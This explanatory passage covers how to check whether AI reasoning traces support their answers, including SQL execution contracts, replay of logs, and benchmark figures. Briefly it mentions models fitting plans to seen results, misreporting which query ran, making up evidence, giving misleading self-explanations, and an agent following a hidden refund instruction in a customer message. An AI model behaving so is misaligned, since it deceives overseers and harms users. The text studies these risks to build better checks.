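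Whether an answer is correct and how good its reasoning is are usually more closely related than this. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how small changes to questions affect models, found that the changes lowered reasoning quality. But on every benchmark in the study, correct answers still tended to come with better reasoning than wrong ones.

### How far the judges could move the figures

Annotators do not all apply the same standard. Wang and colleagues allowed theirs to ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, while Mang and colleagues counted such errors as outcome irrelevance. Mang and colleagues also discarded four problems that were too difficult for their annotators or left them unsure about the solution. They do not report how often their annotators agreed, so it is hard to say how much the 38% would change with different annotators.

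Mang and colleagues used Gemini as the judge for their larger counts. They compared its verdicts with the annotators' on 859 correct answers from the two versions of their small model. The annotators judged the reasoning unsound in 304 of these (35%), and Gemini in 388 (45%). Gemini missed only 9 of the annotators' 304, but it flagged 93 of the 555 solutions the annotators had accepted. On MATH500, Gemini judged 30% unsound, more than double the annotators' 14%. Gemini may have been stricter partly because it was instructed to look for "imprecise points" as well as errors.

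Other model judges may be too lenient. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* reports that when a solution's answer is right, reasoning models routinely overlook its flaws or invent justifications for them, often after working out the answer themselves. Wang and colleagues found that even GPT-4o was poor at identifying the solutions their annotators had marked as false positives.

A judge's missed errors matter most when a model gets many attempts at a problem, because the problem counts as soundly solved if the judge mistakenly accepts even one unsound solution. Suppose that 30 of 1,024 attempts reach the right answer, all through unsound reasoning. If the judge accepts 3% of unsound solutions, as Gemini did, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 60% chance of accepting at least one of the 30.

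False alarms matter most for a model that rarely reasons unsoundly. If 5% of a model's correct answers had unsound working, a judge with Gemini's error rates would flag 97% of those and 17% of the rest, for a reported rate of

0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.17 ≈ 0.21.

More than three-quarters of the solutions it flagged would be sound.

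## What must a trace satisfy to be checkable?

Judges disagree about written solutions partly because they have to interpret each sentence. A database query or a log of tool calls needs less interpretation, so a program can do some of the checking. Dutta and Moharir propose seven criteria for the trace behind an answer taken from a database. It must be explicit, executable, schema-valid, operator-faithful, replayable, answer-consistent and auditable. They call this combination Trace Integrity and regard it as the minimum needed to say that the recorded computation supports the answer. Trace Integrity does not guarantee that the data is complete or suitable for the decision being made.

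### Turning a question into a contract

Analysts ask questions in ordinary language, but a database needs exact operations. Dutta and Moharir call this mismatch the Structure Gap. A colleague would understand "revenue per customer, leaving out trials", but the phrase does not specify which columns to use, how the database marks a trial account, or whether to count customers who bought nothing. A model can describe a sensible plan and still run a query that does something else. Dutta and Moharir's point concerns the form of the record, and they do not claim that language models cannot reason.

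To narrow the gap, they propose an execution contract, a structured record of the intended computation that the model writes before or alongside its query. Take the earlier question of which region has the highest revenue per non-trial customer. Suppose the database has a `customers` table, with each customer's number, region and account type, and a `revenue` table, with each payment's customer number and amount. A contract modelled on Dutta and Moharir's example could look like this.

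| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | Non-trial customers |
| Tables | `customers`, `revenue` |
| Join | Match `customer_id` in both tables, keeping customers with no revenue |
| Filter | `account_type` is not `trial` |
| Group by | `region` |
| Measure | Sum of `amount` divided by the number of distinct customers |
| Plan | Filter, join, group, compute the measure, sort from high to low, take the first |
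| Data | Snapshot of 30 September |

The model then writes the query:

```sql
SELECT c.region,
       SUM(r.amount) * 1.0 / COUNT(DISTINCT c.customer_id) AS per_customer
FROM customers c
LEFT JOIN revenue r ON r.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.account_type <> 'trial'
GROUP BY c.region
ORDER BY per_customer DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

On the original data, the query returns North, with 800 per customer, and the model's answer to the analyst is "North". The trace consists of the contract, query, result and answer. The contract contains only the choices that affect the computation, and Dutta and Moharir do not intend it to reveal how the model arrived at those choices.

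### Six checks that do not depend on what the analyst meant

A trace is explicit if it records the choices needed to compute the answer, such as the measure, the filters, the grouping and how the tables join. A program can check this by rejecting any contract that leaves a required field blank. The contract above passes, but a trace containing only "North, 800" fails because it does not show whether 800 is an average or the largest sale. The program does not check whether the entries are right, so it would also pass a contract that wrongly grouped customers by sales office. A fixed list of required fields also cannot suit every question. This analyst did not ask about a particular period, but the same contract would be incomplete for a question about last quarter.

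An executable trace contains a query, a program or a structured plan that a machine can run or check deterministically. The simplest test is to run it. The query above passes because it runs and returns a row. A paragraph explaining that the model averaged revenue over the paying customers in each region fails, even if it is accurate, because there is nothing to run. Many wrong computations pass this test, including the query that totals revenue.

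A database's schema describes its tables and columns. A schema-valid trace refers only to things that exist in the schema and uses them in the permitted form. A program can look up every name. All five columns used in the query above exist. In Dutta and Moharir's example of a failure, the trace refers to the customer's region, but the database records only the office's region.

Most databases reject a query that contains an unknown column name, but SQLite, a widely used database program, by default treats an unknown name in double quotes as text. If the model misspells its filter column as "acount_type", SQLite compares that text with "trial" for every customer. The two always differ, so the filter excludes nobody. The query runs and still returns North, so only a check against the schema would catch the misspelling.

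A query can also use a column that exists but is the wrong one. Jin and colleagues found a question about enrolment in grades 1 to 12 whose reference query uses a column for K-12 enrolment, which includes kindergarten. The schema check also doesn't cover the values inside a column. If the database stores trial accounts as "Trial" and its comparisons are case-sensitive, a filter meant to exclude "trial" accounts won't remove any of them.

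A trace is replayable if running the computation again on the same data, in the same environment, gives the same result. A program can test this by rerunning the query and comparing the results, though a wrong query will usually pass too. The contract identifies a snapshot, so an auditor can go back to the data as it stood on 30 September and get North and 800 again. A trace that does not identify its data fails, because later payments could change the result. Replay could also fail if North and South both averaged 800, because the query sorts only by that figure and the database could return either one.

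The trace is answer-consistent if the answer given to the user follows from the result. A program can check a one-word answer by comparing it with the result. Here both are North, so a reply of "South" would fail. Longer replies are harder to check. "North, well ahead of South" would be true, but it doesn't follow from the result, because the query returned only its top row and so gave no figure for South. A trace can also be answer-consistent when the query answered a different question from the user's, as when a model totals revenue, gets North and reports North.

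Finally, a trace is auditable if a reviewer or a validation system can inspect it, including its assumptions and the point where something went wrong. Unlike explicitness, which concerns what the model wrote down, auditability also depends on what the system kept and who can read it. A system that deletes the contract and query after sending its answer fails this requirement. A program can confirm that the record exists and that the auditor has permission to open it, but not that the auditor will understand it or notice a mistake. Dutta and Moharir warn that stored traces may contain sensitive details, and recommend access controls, time limits and redaction. However, redaction could remove the filter an auditor needs to see.

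### Does the query compute what the analyst asked for?

A trace is operator-faithful if its operations are those the request requires. For the revenue question, "which region" requires grouping by region, "per non-trial customer" requires a filter and a division by the number of customers, and "highest" requires sorting and taking the top row. The contract and query pass because they contain all of these. A query that totals revenue without dividing by the number of customers fails. Checking this by hand is easy only because a person has already decided what the question means.

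A program can do part of the check by comparing the execution contract with the query and flagging any filter that appears in only one of them. If the filter that excludes trial customers is missing from both, the program can't flag the omission unless it is given that requirement separately. The contract lets the analyst read and dispute the model's interpretation, but someone still has to compare that interpretation with the question.

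An interpretation can easily go unrecorded. Dutta and Moharir's printed contract, for example, gives the columns on which to join the tables but not the type of join. The most common type keeps only customers who appear in both tables, so it drops anyone who bought nothing. If two more non-trial customers signed up in North and bought nothing, the region's average would fall from 800 to 400, below South's 450, and the query above would return South. With the most common join, it would still return North at 800. "Revenue per customer" could mean either, and a checker comparing the printed contract with either query would find no conflict.

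On a benchmark, a program can use the reference query in place of an interpretation. Dutta and Moharir's checker breaks the reference into its filters, joins, groupings and other operations, and compares these with the model's query. It sometimes flags a correct query that is written differently, and it inherits any mistake in the reference. Outside benchmarks, there is usually no reference query to compare with. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that writing reference queries for real users' questions would take a lot of work.

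*ROSE* (2026) describes a scoring method that relies less on the reference. After a query passes one stage, a judge compares it with the reference and decides whether to overturn the pass. The judge is told to uphold a query that fits a reasonable reading of the question, and to record separately whether the reference is correct. The judge also labels disagreements caused by an ambiguous question or by columns that are too similar. A correct query can still pass when the reference is wrong, but the result depends on how the judge reads the question.

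Experts do not always agree on what a question means either. One BIRD question asks how many male patients who had tests between 1995 and 1997 and then received a certain diagnosis did not stay in hospital. Klopfenstein and colleagues compare a query that counts examinations with one that counts distinct patients. Both return 2 on the benchmark's database. They call the question ambiguous because counting examinations would make sense for someone interested in the hospital's workload. Jin and colleagues are stricter, and in five BIRD questions they treat a reference query's failure to count distinct items as an error.

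Even when the operations match the request, they may not do what they appear to do. Another BIRD question asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The reference query sorts the lap times from high to low and takes the first. But the database stores the times as text, so an 11-minute lap sorts below a 2-minute lap because the character 1 comes before 2. The original data did not expose the mistake, so Jin and colleagues added an 11-minute lap that did. A checker that looked only for "sort by lap time, take the first" would have passed the query.

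### How one failure affects the others

Failing one check can mean failing others. A trace with nothing to run cannot be replayed, and a missing column usually stops a query from running. But a query can pass the other six checks and still fail operator fidelity. The query that totals revenue does this when the model supplies a matching contract. The table compares this query with a well-written paragraph that has no query attached.

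| Criterion | What the checker needs besides the trace | Query that totals revenue | Prose alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | A list of required choices | Passes | Passes if it gives them all |
| Executable | A program that can run or check it | Passes | Fails |
| Schema-valid | The schema | Passes | A reader has to match words to columns |
| Replayable | The data and the environment | Passes | Fails |
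| Answer-consistent | The answer given to the user | Passes | A reader has to judge |
| Auditable | Access to the stored record | Passes | A reader can inspect the account, but not a computation |
| Operator-faithful | An interpretation of the request | Fails | A reader can judge the plan, but not what ran |

Only operator fidelity requires the checker to know what the analyst wanted. A company can write the other checks once for its database and apply them to every question. What the analyst wanted changes with each question, and for a new question the only record of it is the analyst's request in ordinary language. If a program could reliably turn that request into the right operations, the company could use it to write the queries.

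### Stating the plan before seeing the data

A model that has seen a result can write a plan to fit it. For example, after seeing North at the top of a table of total revenue, a model might describe North as the region with the highest revenue per customer, although it never planned or computed that figure. To prevent this, Dutta and Moharir propose the Isolation Principle. By default, the model should state its intended computation before it sees any data values, using only the question, the schema, other descriptions of the data and any rules about the data's use.

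They allow exceptions for work that depends on the values themselves, such as summarising an unfamiliar dataset, finding outliers, removing duplicates or choosing a threshold. The contract should then record why the model needed access, what it could read and how that changed the plan.

The audit by Jin and colleagues suggests that such exceptions might be common. In both benchmarks they examined, about 58% of the faulty examples contained a mistake caused by misunderstanding the schema or the data. For instance, the description of one database labels a column "unuseful", although its values distinguish schools from school districts. The reference queries for five questions about schools leave out the filter on that column, and a model planning from the description alone would probably leave it out too. But some of the mistakes in the 58% may have been visible from the schema alone.

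The principle could still work if the model saw only some values. A model can look up how the database marks a trial account without learning which region comes first. A separate checker can examine the data after the model has committed to a query. Jin and colleagues built an agent that checks a query by running small test queries against the database. Human reviewers upheld 83% of the problems it reported in BIRD Mini-Dev.

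Dutta and Moharir's work does not show whether isolation makes traces more reliable. In one of their three prompting methods, the model writes a contract before its query, but they did not vary the point at which the model could see data values in any of the three.

### The same checks on a mathematical solution

In mathematics, the closest thing to a schema is the set of definitions and theorems a solution may use. Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 breaks the rules for division, so it resembles a failure of schema validity. The solution that derived x = −827 and then gave 73 as the answer fails answer consistency. A model can make a solution executable by writing it as a program or as a proof in a language such as Lean, whose proof checker verifies every step. With ordinary written algebra, a program can redo the arithmetic, but the surrounding sentences are harder to check.

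Operator fidelity here means that the formal problem matches the one stated in words. Suppose someone asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both. A program adds the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5, subtracts the 6 multiples of 15, and gets 47. The program runs and gives the same result every time, and the model reports that result. The right answer is 41, because each multiple of 15 appears in both lists and must be subtracted twice.

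An answer key would catch that mistake, but not if the question covered only the numbers from 1 to 14, because no multiple of 15 falls in that range and both methods give 6. A formal proof would not help by itself. A Lean proof that exactly 47 numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5 would be sound but would answer a different question. The proof checker has no access to the English wording, so a person or another program has to check that the formal statement matches it.

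### The same checks on an agent's tool log

In an agent's log, later tool calls often use the results of earlier ones. Zhang's *No Trace, No Claim* (2026) shows that a schema check on such a log has to cover what the tools return as well as what they accept. In Zhang's system, TGMS, a language model plans a series of operations on a graph database. In the first live run, every plan gave its tools valid inputs, but none ran successfully because the model had invented names for the fields in the results. For example, it asked for "count" when the tool returned "rows_total".

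Zhang added a check on result fields that rejects a faulty plan before it runs and shows the model what to repair. With a small, 7-billion-parameter model, 55% of plans ran successfully with the check and 23% without it, but only 14% and 9% of answers were correct. Most of the plans that ran with the check therefore did not lead to a correct answer.

An answer can also follow from the data in its trace and still be wrong because the data is incomplete. In one case, a tool found 343 accounts that a given account could reach, but returned only the first 100, with a note that the list was incomplete. The model counted the rows and reported 100 reachable accounts. Replaying the call would not expose the error, because it would return the same 100 rows. Zhang marks such a result as incomplete and carries the mark through to everything the agent computes from it, so that a count of those rows cannot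 support a claim about all the accounts. In a controlled test, Zhang caught all 15 cases with this marking and none without it.

Omissions are harder to detect. Zhang's checker confirms that each account in an answer appears in the evidence, but it flagged none of 100 answers from which Zhang had removed correct accounts. To check that a list is complete, the checker would need the full result or a guarantee from the database that nothing is missing.

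Zhang also tested what happens when the system removes every claim about a count, value, item or ordering that its log does not support. In 282 runs on one dataset, the system gave 199 answers, and every remaining claim of these kinds passed the checker, but only about 55% of the answers were correct. Zhang notes that the checks cannot establish whether a plan answers the user's question, so a wrong plan can produce an answer that the log fully supports.

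An agent that takes actions for its user also has to report what it has done. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes a system in which a verifier may mark an operation as complete only if it cites existing entries in the record of a successful tool call and the automatic checks pass. The model then writes its reply to the user from these records. The system checks the reply's format but not every claim in it, so the agent could keep accurate records and still tell the user something they do not support.

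### A record for decisions that nobody can run

Many of an agent's decisions rest on arguments that a machine cannot run as it would a query. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose a schema of the same name for recording these arguments in a standard form. It covers a much wider range of claims than an execution contract does. Each record contains the claim, the kind of reasoning it needs, the premises and evidence, objections, anything still missing, and a verdict. The agent must write a record before it may save a memory or approve a plan.

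The record also has a place for assumptions that the original argument left out. Chang and Chang give the example of a speaker who argues that schools should fund music lessons to raise mathematics scores, because students who take music lessons score higher. The argument works only if the lessons cause the higher scores, which the speaker never said. The evaluator can add this assumption but has to mark it as its own reconstruction, so that a later reader can see which parts came from the speaker. This makes a prose argument more explicit, but the evaluator, which may be a language model, may add the wrong assumption.

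In another example, an agent is planning a rescue during a flood. A prediction service gives a boat trip through the North Channel a 0.92 chance of success, but also reports that current conditions are outside the range where its predictions are reliable. The first record marks the decision as deferred and lists a current view of the channel as needed. A drone then finds debris there, so a revised record marks the route as rejected. The system keeps both versions, and the agent sends the boat another way. Chang and Chang invented the scenario and its figures to show how the record works, not as evidence that it would improve rescues.

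Chang and Chang claim that a TRACE record provides "not correctness but attributability", meaning that when the system is wrong, people can find where the error entered. This is a weaker guarantee than Trace Integrity offers for a database query. An auditor can rerun the revenue query and see whether it returns 800, but most entries in a TRACE record have no comparable test. Chang and Chang would send some claims to formal tools, such as proof checkers for deductive arguments, and leave others to models or people.

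Even attributability depends on the entries being true. Chang and Chang acknowledge that their automatic checks test whether the fields are consistent with one another, not whether they are true, so a model that makes up its evidence can pass them all. The record would show which process wrote the false entry, but someone would still have to discover that it was false. A system that acts on the records must also treat an incomplete or unreadable record as a reason not to act, and it may require more evidence for acting than was needed to reach the record's verdict.

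Chang and Chang propose a direct test of whether keeping such a record is worthwhile. Two identical agents would work through the same tasks for several weeks, one saving memories only after writing a record and the other saving them freely. Unless the agent that wrote records made fewer errors and repeated fewer of them, they would conclude that the record is "an archive, not an instrument". They have not yet run the experiment.

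## What does it mean to replay a trace?

A stored trace is more useful if someone can replay it, but people use "replay" for at least four different operations. Suppose a colleague wants to check the analyst's answer, "North". She could give the model the same prompt and see whether it writes the same text. She could run the saved query on the saved data. If an agent did the work, she could step through its log, using the recorded result of each tool call instead of calling the tools again. She could also follow the written steps herself, or have another model follow them.

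Dutta and Moharir's replayability criterion covers only re-running the recorded computation. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to mean repeating an execution under stated conditions and comparing it with the stored record. What a match proves depends on which conditions stayed the same and what was compared.

| Replay | What to store | What a match shows | What a mismatch can mean |
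|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the text again | Full prompt, exact model version, sampling settings, seed, serving software and hardware | The model writes this text under these conditions | A different model or setting, or just a rounding difference |
| Run the program or query again | Program, data snapshot, software version and settings, original result | The program gives the recorded result on this data | The program, data, environment or recorded result is not the original one |
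| Step through an agent's log | Every model and tool response, the request behind it, the order of events, the agent's code and starting state | The code takes the same path when it receives these responses | The code has changed, or the log is incomplete |
| Follow the written steps | The problem, the steps and any definitions they rely on, plus the version and settings of any model that follows them | The steps were enough for this reader to reach the answer | A step is wrong, missing or ambiguous, or the reader slipped |

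### Why the same prompt can give different text

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Above zero, the software draws tokens at random, so reproducing the text requires the seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same text, but in practice it often doesn't.

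The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding 8 to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

The order of the additions changes because a server handles requests from several users together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the hardware divides up the additions differently depending on the batch's size, and that the small differences build up as the model writes. The text one person receives can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

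Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that when a model generates text, users see different results for the same prompt because they can't control which other requests are in the batch. If the server processed exactly the same batch again, it would get exactly the same numbers. The paper rejects the common explanation that results differ because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

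Most rounding differences don't affect the text, because the most probable token stays the most probable. But as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, a tiny difference can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal probabilities, and all the text after that may differ. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

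Both phrases are correct, but the variation can also change how many problems a model gets right. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% across these combinations. Storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 almost eliminated the variation.

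As another remedy, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines that do the additions so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) studies a partial remedy, further training meant to make batch-related rounding less likely to change the chosen token. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) reports that a model running locally repeats its output exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed.

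Someone who uses a model through a company's servers usually can't apply these remedies. Some leading models may not accept a temperature setting, according to Shah. The company may also withdraw the model or update it without changing its name. The recorded settings may also be wrong. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the logs for Claude models recorded a temperature of zero, but the requests omitted the setting, so the models ran at the provider's default.

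A mismatch between the replay and the stored text is weak evidence that anyone altered the stored text, unless the system is known to repeat its output exactly. A match is better evidence that the text came from that model and prompt, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is sound, because the model may have repeated a mistake.

### A query re-run after the table has changed

On 30 September, the analyst's query returned North, which had 800 per non-trial customer to South's 450. Suppose that on 3 October, one of South's two non-trial customers pays another 1,000. South's total for those customers is now 1,900, or 950 per customer. When the colleague runs the query on 4 October, it returns South.

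She can't tell from this result alone whether the data has changed or the original record was wrong. She can find out by running the query on a snapshot, a copy of the data as it stood on 30 September. If it returns North and 800, the stored query reproduces the stored result, and the new payment explains why today's answer differs.

Now suppose the stored result is "North, 1,600". The query still returns 800 on the snapshot, so it can't have produced 1,600 from that data. Since 1,600 is North's total revenue, the model may have run a query for the total and saved a different query in the record. Without the snapshot, the colleague would have seen only that the answer changed from North to South, and she might have blamed the new payment for the whole difference.

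A query can give a different result on the snapshot even if the record is correct. If the query ran at noon and the company made its snapshot at midnight, the snapshot would include any payments made in between. The result may also depend on something outside the data. A query that uses today's date to work out "last quarter" covers April to June when it runs on 30 September, but July to September when it runs on 4 October. The record needs to include the date the query used and the version and settings of the database software.

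A snapshot also preserves any errors and omissions in the data. If the South customer paid in September but the payment was entered late, South was ahead on 30 September, yet the query on the snapshot still returns North. To tell a late entry from a new payment, the colleague would need the date of each payment and the date it was entered.

If the company wants to know which region is ahead now, it should use today's table. Khatchadourian similarly distinguishes between letting an agent call its tools again on changed data and giving it the stored responses.

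### Stepping through an agent's log

An agent's log can be replayed even though the model is unpredictable, because the software can reuse the model's recorded responses. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and decision about which step to run next. In a full replay, the agent's code runs again but receives the saved outputs. No model runs, and the tools don't repeat their actions, so replaying the log of a refund doesn't issue a second refund.

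Chawla and Koul replayed six small recorded failures 20 times each, and every replay was identical to the original. They simulated the model calls, so the test shows that the replay mechanism works, but not how well it works with a real provider's model.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out four conditions for guaranteeing this kind of replay:

- The task, the code and the settings stay the same.
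- The code always does the same thing when it receives the same inputs.
- The log contains every outside response and scheduling decision that affects the agent.
- The software checks that each new request matches the recorded one before it reuses the result.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that makes this last check by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint, of each request. In strict mode, the system also compares the replay with the log event by event and reports the first difference. Chawla and Koul check only that each type of call happens the same number of times, so they can miss a change in order.

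Developers can also replay most of a log but run one part live. In one of Chawla and Koul's cases, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. They sent the model's recorded instruction to a corrected version of the trading tool, which blocked the sale. This shows that the correction would have stopped that mistake. Running the whole agent again might not have tested the correction, because the model might have given a different instruction.

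A log can replay smoothly even if incomplete. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) had two models check financial records, then deleted the first tool call, or all of them, from the logs of 48 runs. The logs from repeated runs of the same case still agreed perfectly, because the same calls were missing from each. A check for required tools caught the deletions in only half the runs, since the tools were optional in the others. A second record, made as each tool finished, revealed every deletion. But the same program kept both records, so a call missing from both would have gone unnoticed.

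Letting the agent work through the task again, by contrast, tests whether its behaviour is stable. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented financial cases, without setting a temperature. On average, 95% of Terra's runs and 94% of Sonnet's gave the most common decision for their case, but only 51.5% and 45% followed the most common sequence of tool calls, including inputs and results. With three runs per case, the lowest possible figure is 33%, which occurs when all three runs differ.

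Some of these differences are only in wording, because any change in the text sent to a tool counts as a difference. Others change the information the agent receives. In one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and decided to escalate each time. But in one run it used a slightly different search term and found no history, while the searches in the other two runs found a record covering 50 earlier cases.

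The number of repeats also affects how stable an agent appears. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The probability that all k runs agree is

0.9^k + 0.1^k,

which is 73% for three runs but only 43% for eight. A fair comparison of two agents therefore needs the same number of runs for each.

### Following the written steps

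Another person can carry out the steps in a paragraph of reasoning, even though it contains no program to run. Nwadike and colleagues describe externalised reasoning as steps that an observer can inspect, check or reuse. If someone follows the steps without seeing the original answer and reaches the same one, the steps were at least sufficient for that person to reach it.

Replaying a trace is difficult because a capable reader may correct the steps without noticing. In Jo's reading problem, the solution gives a pace of −30 pages an hour with 120 pages left. Someone who follows the arithmetic literally gets −4 hours, while someone who understands the problem drops the minus sign and gets 4. A strong model might ignore the steps and solve the problem its own way. The colleague can test for this by changing a number in the steps. If the model still gives the original answer, it probably isn't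 following them.

When readers get different answers from the same trace, its steps may be ambiguous, for instance about whether to count customers who bought nothing. A more formal record leaves less room for interpretation. In *Theorem-Grounded Execution Ontologies for Interpretable Machine Reasoning*, Anantharangachar (2026) turns reasoning into a graph of states and operations, and counts a replay as successful only if the operations, the changes of state and the final state all match the original.

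### A wrong computation can replay perfectly

A match doesn't show that the computation was the one the analyst asked for, since the query that totals revenue passes every replay. An agent can repeat a wrong decision just as reliably. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, the rule required the agent to escalate any discrepancy of 1,000 cents or more. A small Granite model found a discrepancy of 2,000 cents and chose "investigate" in all three runs.

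A replay also doesn't show why the model chose a computation. A full replay of an agent's log doesn't run the model at all. A log with a made-up reason for each tool call could replay just as well as one with the real reasons, because the code acts only on the calls. Generating the text again does run the model, but along with the answer it may repeat a misleading explanation, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 in an addition problem.

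Shah uses replay to find out which step caused an outcome. The method keeps the earlier steps fixed, has the model choose again at one step, and lets the agent continue. It repeats this many times to see how often the outcome changes. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, and then calls the refund tool. Replaying the decision may prevent the refund, but replaying the tool call probably won't, because the model has already decided by then. To find out whether the hidden instruction led to that decision, someone would have to remove the instruction from the message and run the agent again.

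## What happened when answers and traces were scored separately?

Dutta and Moharir tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of about 500 questions from the BIRD benchmark. They prompted the model to write queries in three ways: directly, after summarising the planned operations in words, or after writing an execution contract. They ran each query and counted the answer as correct if the query returned the same set of rows as the benchmark's reference query. A separate program then checked the trace.

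The program tested four of the seven criteria: whether the query ran, whether its tables and columns existed, whether its operations matched the request, and whether the answer followed from the trace. A trace met the explicitness criterion if the model had written the required summary or contract. The researchers did not score replayability or auditability.

| | Query only | Summary first | Contract first |
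|---|---|---|---|
| Queries that ran | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| Correct answers | 20% | 22% | 24% |
| Traces that passed the check | 39% | 43% | 40% |
| CAIT rate | 55.0% (11 of 20) | 59.1% (13 of 22) | 45.8% (11 of 24) |
| 95% confidence interval for the CAIT rate | 31.5–76.9% | 36.4–79.3% | 25.6–67.2% |

Writing a contract first gave the lowest CAIT rate, but this is not evidence that contracts help. Each rate is based on at most 24 correct answers, so the intervals are wide and overlap heavily, and Dutta and Moharir decline to rank the three methods. By a standard power calculation, distinguishing a rate of 55% from one of 46% would take about 460 correct answers per method. At this model's accuracy, getting that many would take roughly 2,000 questions, more than the 1,534 in BIRD's whole development set.

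The accuracy is low for BIRD, where the ten systems that Klopfenstein and colleagues tested scored between 63% and 71% on the development set. Dutta and Moharir deliberately chose a simple setup and warn against reading their figures as a measure of how well the model can write queries.

### Counting the four combinations

The published figures are enough to work out how many outputs had each combination of answer and trace. When the model wrote only a query, 20 answers were correct and 11 of those had traces that failed, leaving 9 with traces that passed. In all, 39 traces passed, so 30 outputs had a wrong answer and a trace that passed. The remaining 50 outputs had a wrong answer and a failed trace. The same subtraction works for the other two methods.

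| | Query only | Summary first | Contract first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, trace passed | 9 | 9 | 13 | 31 |
| Correct answer, trace failed | 11 | 13 | 11 | 35 |
| Wrong answer, trace passed | 30 | 34 | 27 | 91 |
| Wrong answer, trace failed | 50 | 44 | 49 | 143 |

More than half of the 66 correct answers had a trace that failed the check. Dutta and Moharir conclude that answer accuracy and trace validity are separate signals and that evaluators should report both.

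The totals also raise doubt about the check itself. Of the 300 queries, 51 did not run, so they could neither pass the check nor give a correct answer. Among the 249 that did run, 122 passed the check, and 31 of those (25%) gave correct answers. The other 127 failed the check, and 35 of those (28%) gave correct answers. Knowing that a query had passed would not have helped predict whether its answer was correct. A modest link is still possible, because with samples of this size the true rate of correct answers could be about 9 percentage points higher for passing queries than for failing ones, or 13 points lower. The uncertainty may be greater because the three methods used the same questions.

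A good check should have shown a strong link between the two scores, because both depend on the same reference query. A model's query that performs the same operations as the reference on the same database will return the same rows, apart from complications such as ties. Yet 91 of the 122 queries that passed the check returned something else. Mistakes in the reference queries can't explain this, because a query that reproduced a faulty reference would return the same faulty result, and the researchers would have counted it as correct. So in most of the 91 cases, the checker must have passed a query that differed from the reference in a way that changed the result.

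### What the checker compares

The checker tests whether the model's query contains the operations in the reference query. A missing filter, wrong grouping or wrong sort is a critical mismatch, and the trace fails.

This approach can reject a sound query because SQL offers many ways to write the same computation. One query in BIRD selects tests from 1995 to 1997 by extracting the year from each date, while another compares the full date with 1 January 1995 and 31 December 1997. Both select the same tests, but a program that compares the filters piece by piece may treat them as different.

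Joins cause similar trouble. One BIRD reference query finds the most viewed post on a website, takes its owner's ID and looks up the owner's name. A model's query instead joins the posts table to the users table, sorts by views and takes the top row. Both queries return the same name if the most viewed post has a listed owner and no other post has as many views. A checker could still flag the join because the reference query doesn't have one.

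A trace can also fail because of the text the model wrote to accompany the query. With the contract-first method, a mismatch between the contract and the query fails the trace even if the query is right. With the summary-first method, 83 queries ran, but only 67 outputs passed the check that the answer followed from both the query and the summary. Some correct answers may therefore have failed because the model described a good query badly.

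The checker may also miss filters with the wrong value, because Dutta and Moharir's list of critical failures includes missing filters but not incorrect values. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) gives an example where the question asks what percentage of certain recipes are sodium-free. The benchmark's hint defines this as sodium equal to 0, but the model counted every recipe with sodium below 5. The correct query and the model's query both test the sodium column and calculate a percentage, so a checker that ignored the number would pass the model's query.

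The list doesn't include output columns either. If the answer to a question is a driver and the reference returns only an ID number, a query that also returns the driver's name will produce different rows. The researchers would mark it wrong, although it found the right driver. The published results do not show how many of the 91 cases were like this and how many involved a real error in the computation.

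### A similar gap in mathematics

Anantharangachar's system turns reasoning into graphs and applies two kinds of check to each graph. Contracts set out what must hold before and after each operation, and predicates test whether a state meets the conditions that give it the right meaning. In June 2026, Anantharangachar reported that contract checks passed on 99.9% of problems derived from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and predicate checks on 77.5%. Anantharangachar interprets this as a sign that many graphs have the right structure but violate a semantic condition.

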